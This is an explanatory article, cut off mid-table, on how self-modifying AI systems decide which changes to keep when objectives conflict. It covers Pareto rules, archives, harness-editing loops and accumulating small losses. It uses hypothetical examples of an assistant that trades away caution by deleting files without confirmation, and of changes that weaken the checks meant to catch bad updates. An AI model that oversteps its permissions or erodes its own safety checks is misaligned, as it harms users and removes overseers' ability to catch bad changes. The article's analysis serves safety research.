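# When a Self-Modification Counts as an Improvement Across Competing Objectives

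## What does it mean for a system to improve itself when it has several objectives?

A self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training), code, instructions, memory or tools, or to its successor. A system that can modify itself needs some way to decide which changes to keep. With one objective, the rule is simply to keep a change if it raises the score. But most systems have several objectives, and a change that helps with one often hurts another. For example, an assistant that stops asking its users for permission will complete more tasks, but it will also delete more files that people wanted to keep.

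The incumbent is the version now in use. The candidate is the changed version that may replace it, and the acceptance rule is the test that determines whether it does.

Most current AI work on this question concerns agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' self-modifications by what they change. An agent can update the weights of its underlying model, which is slow but gives more stable results, or it can edit its harness, the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model, which is faster and easier to undo. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a four-stage loop for improving a harness: diagnose the current harness's failures, propose an edit, validate the edited version using the acceptance rule, and deploy it if it passes.

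In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind in which each model edited its own instructions and tools while its weights stayed fixed. The evaluation software grouped the agent's failed tasks by cause, and the same model then proposed small edits aimed at those causes. For MiniMax M2.5, the accepted edits encouraged the agent to create required output files earlier and to break off unproductive runs of tool calls. The loop tested each candidate on two sets of tasks, one whose records had guided the edits and one whose records the model never received. It accepted a candidate if the pass rate rose on at least one set and fell on neither. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5's pass rate on the second set rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. This figure is not an independent test, because the loop had also used that set to choose among edits.

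*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports that the best of 13 frontier models closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score on 45 AI research tasks. It concludes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving the process that builds them, has not yet arrived.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives an exact rule for accepting a self-modification. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome one number, so any two outcomes can be ranked. In Schmidhuber's standard case, that number is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

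The initial program has two parts. One deals with the environment, and it may be quite a poor problem solver. The other is a proof searcher, which systematically generates pairs, each made up of some replacement code and a proof about that code. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment, the rewards, the costs of computation and the utility function. The machine runs the replacement code as soon as the searcher proves a theorem of this form, where u stands for expected utility:

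u(switch now) > u(carry on unchanged)

The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of carrying on unchanged. This includes continuing to search, so it already accounts for any better rewrite that the searcher might find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. The left-hand side likewise includes the effects of any changes the new code later makes to itself. A rewrite that brought a quick reward but crippled all later progress would fail the test if the loss outweighed the reward. The machine may change its utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one.

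With one utility function, this settles in principle whether a rewrite is an improvement. Each side of the inequality is a single number, so the two sides can always be compared. If a rewrite uses time or memory, or trades one kind of reward for another, the number already includes that. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing which self-modifications to accept as a central challenge, and Schmidhuber's answer as optimal in theory but hard to use because it relies on formal proofs.

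The answer rests on large assumptions. The axioms must be consistent, they must describe the machine and its environment correctly, and the improvement must be provable. Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. This follows from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

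In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved a related limit. No automatic acceptance rule that always finishes with an answer can accept every true improvement and nothing else. Given such a rule and an incumbent that scores 0, one can build a candidate that runs the rule on its own code, then scores 0 if the rule accepts it and 1 if the rule rejects it. If the rule accepts the candidate, it accepts something no better than the incumbent, and if it rejects the candidate, it rejects a real improvement. A rule based on proofs, like the Gödel machine's, avoids false acceptances but misses infinitely many true improvements.

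This is a worst case, and the proof uses a contrived candidate. Moser and colleagues point out that a rule can check a finite list of candidates exhaustively if it puts a time limit on each evaluation, but its guarantee then covers only what the candidates do within that limit. Builders of real systems have mostly given up on proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, call it "impossible in practice" to prove that most changes bring a net benefit, and they test each new version on coding benchmarks instead. Their example is a testing tool, which may confuse a coding agent if the tool's builders tuned it for a different setup, even though adding it sounds like an obvious benefit. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical certificate that carries a limited risk of error.

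Tests and certificates relax the demand for proof but leave in place the assumption that utility is a single number. Schmidhuber's axioms define the value of the machine's whole lifetime as one number computed from all its rewards and costs. Whoever writes that axiom decides, before the machine starts running, how much of one good thing makes up for the loss of another.

### Sorting changes by several scores

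Now suppose that nobody has made that decision. A company runs an assistant that edits its own instructions. The company's engineers score every version from 0 to 100 on task success (how often it does what the user asked), truthfulness (how often its statements are correct) and caution (how reliably it checks before doing something that is hard to undo). The list of a version's scores, one for each objective, is its objective vector. Here are the incumbent and four candidates, with invented figures:

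| Version | Change to the instructions | Task success | Truthfulness | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | None | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| A | Look up facts before answering | 64 | 83 | 70 |
| B | Repeat all the instructions at every step | 57 | 80 | 68 |
| C | Delete files without asking for confirmation | 72 | 80 | 58 |
| D | Give one firm answer instead of several hedged ones | 75 | 79 | 70 |

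Compared with the top row, the four candidates fall into three classes. Candidate A is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one objective better and none worse. It raises task success and truthfulness and leaves caution unchanged. Candidate B is simply worse, since it loses on two objectives and gains on none. Candidates C and D are trade-offs because each makes at least one objective better and at least one worse.

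The formal version uses dominance, which *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) defines for scores where lower is better. When higher is better, version x dominates version y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every objective i and xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one objective j. So A dominates the incumbent, and the incumbent dominates B.

The Pareto front is the set of reachable versions that no other reachable version dominates. If only the five versions in the table are reachable, the front consists of A, C and D. The incumbent is excluded because A dominates it, and B is also dominated. C is on the front even though D beats it on task success and by twelve points on caution. C scores one point higher than D on truthfulness, which is enough to prevent D from dominating it because dominance does not depend on the size of a difference.

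### Why many pairs go unranked

Emmerich and Deutz note that dominance is a strict partial order. No version dominates itself, and since A dominates the incumbent and the incumbent dominates B, A also dominates B. The order is partial because some pairs have no ranking. A complete order compares every pair, either placing one version ahead or treating the two as equally good. A utility function supplies a complete order, but someone first has to add preferences that the scores do not contain, such as the weights in a weighted sum.

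The five versions form ten pairs, and dominance ranks only three of those pairs, which is about what one should expect. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, calculate the chance that one of two randomly chosen options dominates the other, assuming that the objectives are independent and that ties are too rare to matter. Each option is equally likely to win on any given objective, so the chance that a particular option wins on all m objectives is 1/2ᵐ. Either option could be the winner, which doubles the chance to 1/2ᵐ⁻¹. That is a quarter for three objectives and 1 in 512 for ten.

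As the number of objectives grows, so does the share of solutions on the Pareto front. On randomly generated test problems, Allmendinger and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of all solutions were on the front with two objectives, about half with seven and more than 99% with twenty. With that many objectives, we learn almost nothing from knowing that a version is on the front.

A candidate is usually an edited copy of the incumbent rather than a random draw, and a small edit may leave most of the scores unchanged. The comparison then depends only on the objectives whose scores changed. Dominance is also more common when objectives tend to rise together and rarer when they conflict, as task success and caution probably do fairly often.

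Treating unranked versions as equally good leads to a contradiction. Dominance does not rank B against C, or C against the incumbent. If unranked meant equal, B would equal C and C would equal the incumbent, so B would equal the incumbent, but the incumbent dominates B. For the same reason, giving each version a single numerical score cannot reproduce dominance exactly. If the incumbent scores higher than B, C's score must differ from at least one of theirs, which ranks a pair that dominance leaves unranked.

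Decision theory traditionally assumes that any two outcomes can be compared, which is called the completeness axiom. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the axiom fails for living things, because organisms in different ecological niches have no common scale on which one is better. It concludes that no single reward number can represent what such creatures pursue. Another of its examples, justice and mercy, is perhaps closer to the assistant's case. But an unranked pair in the table does not show that truthfulness and task success are incomparable in this sense. The engineers may have definite views about how much of one they would give up for the other and never have written them down.

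Some procedures can work with unranked pairs. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training language models on programs that pass some tests and fail others. In one example, the first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. The first dominates the third, and the second is unranked against both. A reward for passing every test gives all three programs zero, so it misses the first program's improvement over the third. A count of passed tests ranks the first program above the second, even though the first does not dominate the second. The method learns from the one ranked pair and leaves the other two pairs unranked.

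An acceptance rule cannot leave a trade-off undecided, because the candidate either replaces the incumbent or it doesn't. A rule that rejects every unranked candidate in effect favours whichever version came first.

### What the scores leave open

The sorting above accepted the table's results as given. It did not address whether a measured gain is real, whether the change lost something that nobody measured, or who decides how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. These questions need different remedies, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

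Candidate A's task success rose from 60 to 64. If the engineers ran each version once on its own sample of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so chance alone could easily produce a gain of four. Testing each version on more tasks would reduce that error.

Whether a modification is a Pareto improvement depends on which objectives people choose to list. If A makes the assistant look up facts by pasting users' private documents into a search engine, more testing on the same three objectives would not measure the loss of privacy, and none of the scores need fall. Once the engineers add privacy as a fourth objective, A may turn out to be a trade-off, even though the assistant has not changed.

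Candidates C and D raise a different difficulty, which would remain even with perfect measurement and a complete list. D gains fifteen points of task success and loses one point of truthfulness, while C gains twelve points of task success and loses twelve of caution. Many people would accept D and reject C. To do so, they need an exchange rate, meaning how many points on one objective make up for losing a point on another, and the table does not contain one. The engineers, the users or the assistant itself could set the rate. If it is written into instructions the assistant can edit, a self-modification can change it too.

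## Can a system accept only changes that make nothing worse?

A system can avoid setting an exchange rate by refusing every trade-off. Under the strict Pareto rule, a candidate replaces the incumbent only if it dominates the incumbent, meaning that it scores no lower on any objective and higher on at least one. Of the assistant's four candidates, only A would pass, because B, C and D each lower at least one score.

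The rule is transitive, which means that a series of accepted changes is itself an improvement. Suppose a system starts as version x₀ and accepts n changes, becoming x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, and let fᵢ(x) be the score of version x on objective i. The proof takes two lines:

1. No accepted change lowers any score, so fᵢ(xₙ) ≥ fᵢ(xₙ₋₁) ≥ … ≥ fᵢ(x₀) for every objective i.
2. The first change raised some score fⱼ, and no later change lowered it, so fⱼ(xₙ) > fⱼ(x₀).

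If the engineers measure without error, the system is therefore at least as good as the original on every listed objective, however many changes it has accepted. They only need to compare each candidate with the latest version, not with the original. Under a rule that allows small losses, that comparison isn't enough, because the losses can add up. The system also can't return to an earlier version, because that would mean giving up a gain. Eventually, it must stop accepting changes. With three objectives scored in whole points from 0 to 100, each accepted change raises the sum of the scores by at least one, so the system can accept at most 300 changes.

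The proof covers only the listed objectives, and it assumes that the system tests every version it adopts against the previous one. Real systems can break the second condition.

### The strict rule in Self-Harness

Zhang and colleagues apply the rule to two objectives in Self-Harness, the loop in which a model edits its own harness. They split each benchmark into held-in tasks, whose failure records guide the edits, and held-out tasks, whose records the model never receives. The objectives are the number of passed attempts on each set.

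The evaluation software groups held-in failures by cause. It describes each one in three parts: what the benchmark's checker rejected, what the agent was doing wrong, and how that behaviour contributed to the failure. It groups two failures only if all three parts match. Two runs that time out may need different repairs, for example if one agent kept repeating a broken command and the other spent too long exploring. The model receives these groups, examples of successful behaviour to preserve, and summaries of earlier edits. It proposes several edits in each round, and every edited version gets two attempts at each task.

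The loop rejects any edit that reduces the number of passes on either the held-in or the held-out tasks. It would therefore reject an edit that gained ten held-in passes and lost one held-out pass, even though the total would rise by nine.

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop with three models on three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software projects) and AppWorld (tasks across several simulated apps). These are the pass rates, in per cent, before and after:

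| Benchmark | Model | Held-in tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5 → 58.2 | 34.8 → 40.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1 → 42.5 | 18.2 → 39.4 |
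| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5 | 53.7 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7 → 62.8 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| AppWorld | GLM-5 | 47.8 → 92.2 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

All eighteen rates rose. Some of the gains on AppWorld came from telling the agent to read every page of a list before acting on it. In one task, MiniMax M2.5 had to collect shares of a dinner bill. With the initial harness, it asked all seven guests for money. With the final harness, it found that four had already paid and asked only the other three. The smallest gain, GLM-5's on the held-out SWE-bench tasks, was one extra pass in 66 attempts.

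These results show that a loop with a strict rule can make a lot of progress. They are weaker evidence about conflicting objectives, because both objectives are task success, measured on different samples of tasks. An edit that helps on one sample will usually help on the other, but an edit that improves task success is much less likely to improve caution too.

They also compare final harnesses only with initial ones, so they do not isolate the effect of the acceptance rule. *GRASP* (2026) provides more direct evidence of that effect. Its agents write themselves short behavioural guides, called skills, and test each edit on examples they previously failed and examples they previously passed. Writing skills without this test brought no gain over having no skills.

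Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that Self-Harness applies its rule to aggregate scores. The rule therefore guarantees only that neither of the two totals gets worse. An edit that fixes six held-in tasks and breaks five others counts as an improvement, though people who relied on those five would probably disagree.

### Do the accepted edits still help together?

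When several edits pass in the same round, Self-Harness merges them into the next version. Each edit passed as a single change to the incumbent, but the algorithm adopts the merged version without testing it first. The next round measures the merged version only as the new baseline. If it scored lower than its predecessor, the loop would not restore the predecessor, and it would compare later candidates against the lower score.

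This breaks the first line of the proof, which requires every adopted version to score at least as high as the one before. Zhang and colleagues limit merging to "compatible" edits, but their algorithm doesn't test for compatibility. They report that no promoted harness lowered either pass rate and that all nine final harnesses beat the initial ones. So merging seems to have done no lasting harm in these runs, although the rule did not ensure this.

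Shah and Kathrotia list five recurring problems of self-improving harnesses, one of which is that edits that pass individually can fail when combined. In their example, one edit shortens the output of commands and another adds a check that reads error reports in that output. Each may be useful, but the first can cut the lines that the second needs.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Ripples*, measured a severe case. Their agent repairs damaged workflow files, which an external service must accept before anyone can use them. One edit added an instruction to look up resources only for references the agent was adding to the file. By itself, this edit raised the average reward on the training tasks by 0.0465. After the system had accepted four other edits, the same edit lowered the reward on a second set of tasks by 0.2257, and the share of files the service accepted fell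 from 35.4% to zero. One of the earlier edits required the agent to fill in real resource identifiers, but the new edit exempted identifiers already in the damaged file, so out-of-date ones remained. The agent's records support this explanation, although the exact size of the reversal is uncertain because the two rewards come from different tasks.

As a remedy, Mao and colleagues propose testing accepted edits in sequence. Their system, RIPPLE, ranks the edits by how much each helps alone, then tests them in that order, each on top of the edits it has already accepted. This is how it caught the harmful edit. RIPPLE's thresholds allow small losses, but the same procedure with a strict threshold would restore the proof. Self-Harness could get the same guarantee by testing the merged version as one more candidate and adopting the best single edit if the merged version failed.

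### Training on responses that are better on every objective

A system can also apply the strict rule to the examples it learns from. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from conflicts in the human preference data used to train language models. The data contain pairs of responses to the same question, with a label for each objective showing which response is better, and the labels often disagree. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, the more helpful response was the less harmless one in 53.83% of pairs. Training on such a pair pushes the model in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues increased the share of conflicting pairs, the resulting models got worse on both objectives.

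Their solution is to have the model write a third response that beats both originals on every objective. First they train a separate copy of the model for each objective and sample responses from blends of the copies. The model then criticises and rewrites these responses. Finally, a filter keeps a response only if it outscores both originals on every objective and on several weighted mixtures of the objectives. If several responses to a question qualify, the filter takes the one with the highest average score. The copies then train on pairs in which the new response is always the better one, so the labels no longer conflict.

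The filter found a suitable response for 2,102 of 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails examples. On HelpSteer, where the objectives were correctness and verbosity (length and detail), it found one for 369 of 582. On BeaverTails, the method improved on the baselines by an average of 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness, as scored by separate reward models. Removing the filter reduced performance more than removing the rewriting step, which suggests that the strict test contributed to the improvement.

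But the filter relied on the trained copies' own scores. When Li and colleagues scored the chosen BeaverTails responses with the separate reward models, the responses were much more harmless than the originals but about 0.4 points less helpful. By that measure they were trade-offs on average, even though each had passed a strict Pareto test. Such a test can still accept trade-offs if the scores it uses are inaccurate.

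The experiments also covered only two objectives at a time, models of about seven billion parameters and a single round of training. Li and colleagues leave open whether a model could keep finding such responses over many rounds. A strict rule for choosing examples does not guarantee that the trained model is a Pareto improvement on its predecessor, so one would still have to test the model itself.

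### How often can a change pass?

Suppose a random change has a 50% chance of improving each of k objectives and a 50% chance of worsening it, independently of the others. The change passes the strict rule only if it improves all k, which has a probability of 1/2ᵏ.

Each added objective halves the share of changes that pass. With three objectives, one change in eight passes. With ten, one in 1,024 does, so a system would have to test about a thousand changes on average for each one it accepted.

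Real proposals do better than this. A proposer that understands the system will help more often than it hurts. If each objective has a 90% chance of going up, about 35% of changes pass with ten objectives. Small edits also leave many scores alone. If each of the ten objectives has an 80% chance of staying the same and is otherwise equally likely to rise or fall, about 24% of changes pass. This is a good reason to request minimal edits, as Self-Harness does. The 24% figure depends on exact measurement, because with noisy tests an untouched objective will appear to fall about half the time. Generating more candidates also helps. Li and colleagues found suitable responses for most of their examples partly because they generated several responses to each question.

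Still, acceptance tests can reject many good changes. Cai and colleagues tested 288 proposed modifications to an agent that writes data-science code, using a rule that required statistical evidence of a gain on failed tasks and limited change on solved ones. The rule accepted two. In fresh runs on other tasks, between 26% and 39% of the modifications appeared to meet the same target, depending on how the agent had generated them. The rule missed these because it required proof from small tests, even though it allowed some losses that a strict Pareto rule would not. A strict rule that required such proof for every objective would face the same difficulty with each one.

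Other experiments suggest that refusing trade-offs may sacrifice little performance. Shah and Kathrotia compared two ways of improving a bug-fixing agent. The first rewrote the whole harness with no acceptance test. The second edited one part at a time and rejected any edit that lowered the score on a validation set or exceeded a limit on computation. This method rejected an edit that let the agent take 18 turns per task instead of 12. The edit raised accuracy on the development tasks, but it lowered accuracy on the validation tasks and exceeded the computation limit. On a small sample of 40 new tasks, the first agent solved 17 and the second solved 16, and the second used about a tenth as much text per task.

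Mao and colleagues applied two stricter rules to the candidates from one of their runs. Both rules kept a single edit, while RIPPLE's tolerant rule had kept four. The version with one edit earned a higher reward on new tasks, 0.625 against 0.599. However, a different run under the tolerant rule produced the best version overall, with a reward of 0.644.

### The starting point and the order of changes

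The strict rule compares each candidate with the system's current version. In the earlier table, it rejects candidate D because truthfulness falls from 80 to 79. If the current version had scored 78 on truthfulness, both A and D would have passed. The system would then have kept whichever it tested first and rejected the other, because moving from A to D lowers truthfulness and moving from D to A lowers task success.

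The rule protects a bad starting point as much as a good one, so it can block a change that would make a system more cautious. Suppose the company had launched its assistant with C's instructions, which let it delete files without asking, and an engineer then proposed that it ask for confirmation first. Caution would rise from 58 to 70, but task success would fall from 72 to 60, so the rule would block the change.

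The system stops when every available change would make something worse, though a better version may be only a few changes away. For example, one edit might let the assistant delete files without asking, and another might make it keep a copy of every deleted file, which slows it down a little. The rule rejects the first for lowering caution and the second for lowering task success. Together they might be a clear improvement, since a user could recover any deleted file, but the system would have to test them as a single change to discover this.

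Shah and Kathrotia report that loops which keep improving a single version often stall because fixing one group of tasks makes another group worse. *HarnessX* (2026) seems to contain an example. Its loop improved 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but GPT-5.4's success rate did not change on GAIA, a benchmark of varied questions for AI assistants. *HarnessX* attributes the stall to using one harness for such varied tasks, and reports that keeping separate variants solved the problem. With separate variants, the system can accept a change that helps one kind of task even if it would hurt others.

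### How finely should the objectives be divided?

Whether the rule accepts a change also depends on how people divide the objectives. Suppose the assistant's caution score of 70 is the average of three scores: 80 for checking before it deletes files, 70 for checking before it spends money and 60 for checking before it posts in public. A candidate changes these to 77, 70 and 69 and leaves everything else the same. The average rises to 72, so the candidate is a Pareto improvement if caution counts as one objective. If the three scores count separately, the candidate is a trade-off because the first score falls, and the rule rejects it.

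Merging objectives has the opposite effect. If the engineers average task success and truthfulness into one score called answer quality, the incumbent scores 70 and candidate D scores 77. D now passes, although it hasn't changed. The average treats one point of task success as worth one point of truthfulness, and the strict rule was supposed to avoid setting such an exchange rate.

Splitting an average into its parts can only make the rule stricter. If no part falls and at least one rises, the average must rise, so any change that passes the divided test also passes the combined one. But a change can pass the combined test and fail the divided one, because the average can rise while one part falls. People can therefore ask for more objectives to try to block changes, or for fewer to help them pass. If each task in a benchmark were its own objective, an edit that fixed fifty tasks and broke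 one would fail. That is too strict for most purposes, but it might be right if the broken task were shutting down safely when told to.

I don't think there is a neutral way to divide the list. A reasonable guide is to separate two things if people would object to losing one in exchange for the other.

### When stopping is what we want

For safety properties, it may be an advantage that the rule stops. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that judges an endless series of proposed changes. The chances of accepting an unsafe change at each step must add up to a finite number, which leaves some possibility that the gate never accepts one. The chances of accepting a beneficial change must add up to infinity, so that the system keeps improving. If a gate cannot meet both conditions, either unsafe changes accumulate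 or improvement stops.

Stopping is usually the easier of these two failures to recover from. The system still behaves as it did when people last tested it, and they can loosen the rule later if they decide a particular trade-off is worth making. If the system has instead traded away its caution, it may already have destroyed something or weakened the test that would have caught the next bad change.

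This argument works best for a short list of properties that people have good reason to protect. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for safety invariants, conditions that every new version must satisfy, because a harness could otherwise improve its average score while becoming less safe or failing at rare but important tasks. An invariant usually sets a fixed minimum, but the strict Pareto rule makes every gain the new minimum. If an edit raises the caution score from 70 to 85 by making the assistant ask permission even to rename a file, the rule will block a later edit that removes the pointless questions and lowers the score to 80.

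Safety properties can also conflict. If the company discovers that its assistant is helping people commit fraud, it may want to let human reviewers read more of its conversations. That would improve oversight but reduce privacy, so a strict rule that protects both would block the change, and the fraud would continue.

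## Can a series of acceptable changes leave the system worse off?

The strict rule guarantees that a series of accepted changes is an improvement, but only by rejecting every trade-off. Developers who find this too restrictive can instead accept any candidate that the incumbent does not dominate, or ignore losses up to a fixed size. Under either approach, each change can look reasonable while the system ends up worse than it began on every objective.

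### Accepting anything the incumbent does not dominate

This rule rejects only candidates that are worse all round, so it accepts every trade-off. Suppose a system has two objectives, starts with scores of (5, 5) and considers two changes in turn:

1. The first candidate scores (7, 3). The first score has risen, so the incumbent does not dominate the candidate, and the candidate passes.
2. The next candidate scores (4, 4). The second score has risen from 3 to 4, so this candidate passes too.

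The system now scores (4, 4), which is worse than (5, 5) on both objectives. If someone then proposes the original version again, it also passes. The system could repeat this cycle forever, with every change accepted.

The same thing can happen to the assistant in the earlier table. Candidate C, which deletes files without asking, passes because it raises task success from 60 to 72. Candidate B then passes when compared with C because it raises caution from 58 to 68. But the original assistant dominates B, so the two accepted changes produce a version that the rule would have rejected as a single change.

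Dominance is transitive, but "does not dominate" is not, so comparing a new version only with the latest one doesn't show whether an earlier one dominates it. The system can also decline almost without limit. It can go from (5, 5) to (6, 0) and then to (1, 1), because a version that scores very low on one objective is easy to beat on that objective. The rule also rejects few changes. If a random change is equally likely to raise or lower each objective, it is as unlikely to fail this rule as to pass the strict one.

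### Keeping an archive

A system can prevent this decline by keeping an archive of every version that no other known version dominates. It adds a candidate only if no archived version dominates it, and then removes any versions that the candidate dominates. In the example, the archive contains (5, 5) and (7, 3) when the system tests (4, 4), which it rejects because (5, 5) dominates it.

An archive with no size limit never gets worse. A member leaves only when a version that dominates it takes its place, and anything that later dominates the replacement also dominates the member that left. So for every version tested, the archive contains that version or one at least as good on every objective.

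But the archive can become very large, because with many objectives few versions dominate one another. *On Sequential Online Archiving of Objective Vectors* (López-Ibáñez, Knowles and Laumanns, 2011) examines fixed-size archives. A full archive may have to discard a version that nothing dominates in order to admit another. It keeps no record of what it discarded, so it can later admit a version that the discarded one would have kept out.

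*Multi-Objective Archiving* (Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao, 2023) illustrates this with an archive that has three places and discards the most crowded version, a common way to keep the members varied. The following invented scores behave the same way. For each version between the two extremes, the rule adds up the gaps between its two neighbours on both objectives, then discards the version with the smallest total.

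| Step | Archive before | Candidate | Discarded | Archive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 10), (7, 3), (10, 0) | (3, 6) | (7, 3) | (0, 10), (3, 6), (10, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 10), (3, 6), (10, 0) | (5, 3) | (3, 6) | (0, 10), (5, 3), (10, 0) |

In step 1, the total is 13 for (7, 3) and 14 for (3, 6), so the archive drops (7, 3). In step 2, the total is 12 for (3, 6) and 13 for (5, 3), so the archive drops (3, 6). The archive now has (5, 3) instead of (7, 3), which is a loss of two points on the first objective and no gain on the second.

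López-Ibáñez and his co-authors constructed a longer sequence that has this effect on NSGA-II, a widely used optimization algorithm. When its archive had 20 places, the archive was worse at step 58 than at step 56. They designed the sequence to cause this problem, but the problem also occurs in ordinary use. The 2023 survey reports that on some standard test problems, most of the final solutions from NSGA-II and two other popular algorithms were worse than solutions the same search had found and discarded.

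Some small archives avoid the problem. One kind, once full, admits a candidate only if it dominates a current member. This archive cannot deteriorate, but its members tend to cluster in a small part of the front. Another kind replaces a member with a candidate only if doing so enlarges the region of possible scores that its members jointly dominate. That archive never gets worse as a whole, although a single member may be worse than one discarded earlier. No archive of limited size is guaranteed to always hold the best possible set, because it has to discard versions before later ones arrive.

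Even an unlimited archive excludes only versions that are worse than another on some objective and better on none. A system that always runs the newest archived version could move from scores of (5, 5) to (7, 3), then to (9, 1) and (10, 0). None of these versions dominates another, but the score on the second objective has fallen to zero. If that objective were caution, few people would call the result an improvement.

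### How GEPA uses its archive

An archive also leaves open which of its members the system should run. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, deal with this by using one rule to search and another to choose the final version. GEPA is a prompt optimizer, a program that improves the written instructions of a system built on language models. It treats each task in a validation set as a separate objective, and it repeats these steps until it has used up its budget:

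1. It finds the best score so far on each validation task and lists the versions that achieved it, leaving out any version that another on the list dominates.
2. It picks one of the remaining versions at random as a parent. A version that leads on more tasks has a greater chance.
3. It runs the parent on a few training tasks. A language model reads the records and any feedback, such as error messages, and rewrites one of the parent's prompts.
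4. If the new version scores higher than its parent on those few tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on every validation task.

GEPA returns the version with the highest average score on the validation tasks. The original stays in the pool, so the returned version's average on those tasks cannot be lower than the original's, though it may do worse on some of them.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's search with one that always modified the version with the best average, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four benchmarks. The average test score rose from 48.84 to 61.28 with GEPA's search and to 54.89 with the alternative. The alternative tended to get stuck because, after an early success, it used its remaining attempts to try to refine the same version. GEPA could also start from versions that had a lower average but led on a few tasks.

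The experiment suggests that keeping trade-offs available during a search helps, even if the developers want only one version at the end. Choosing that version still requires an exchange rate, and the final average sets one by counting every validation task equally. The guarantee also covers only the validation tasks. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different versions lowered Qwen3 8B's test score on an instruction-following benchmark from 36.90 to 28.23.

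### Overlooking small losses

The other way to relax the strict rule is to add a tolerance margin, so that a candidate passes if at least one score rises and no score falls by more than the margin. With a margin of one point, the assistant's candidate D would pass because it loses only one point of truthfulness, but candidate C would still fail.

A margin is also needed in practice, because a test on a limited number of tasks can never prove that a score has not fallen at all, but it can provide good evidence that it has not fallen by much.

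However, the rule ignores the size of the gain. With the same one-point margin, it would accept a candidate that loses a full point on both truthfulness and caution to gain a tenth of a point on task success. One such change might not matter, but a system that modifies itself often could accept many of them.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies what happens when such losses accumulate. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. That year it outlined a framework in which a manufacturer would agree on a procedure with the FDA in advance and then release updates without further review. The proposal did not specify how the procedure should decide which updates to accept.

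Their main example is software that detects a disease. It has two objectives, which medical researchers call endpoints. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. Feng and colleagues describe the acceptable updates as a graph in which every possible model is a point. An arrow runs from model f to model g if g is an acceptable replacement for f. Writing mₖ for the score on endpoint k and εₖ for its margin, the arrow exists if:

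- mₖ(g) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every endpoint k, and
- mₖ(g) > mₖ(f) for at least one endpoint k.

When every margin is zero, this is the strict Pareto rule, and the arrows are transitive. But if a margin is positive, there can be arrows from f to g and from g to h but none from f to h. A system can then get from f to h in two acceptable steps, even though the rule doesn't allow the direct change.

Drug researchers already knew this problem as bio-creep. Some trials aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial uses the most recently approved drug for comparison, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much less effective than the first. Feng and colleagues expected the danger to be greater for software, because a manufacturer can change software far more quickly and easily than a drug.

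### Twenty small updates

In one of their simulations, the margin was 0.05 on both endpoints. Each proposed model was worse than the current one by half the margin (0.025) on one endpoint and better by a quarter of it (0.0125) on the other. The proposals alternated between the two endpoints. If the software starts at 0.90 on both and the procedure accepts every proposal, the scores change as follows:

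| Updates accepted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.9125 |
| 2 | 0.8875 | 0.8875 |
| 3 | 0.8625 | 0.9000 |
| 4 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 |
| 20 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |

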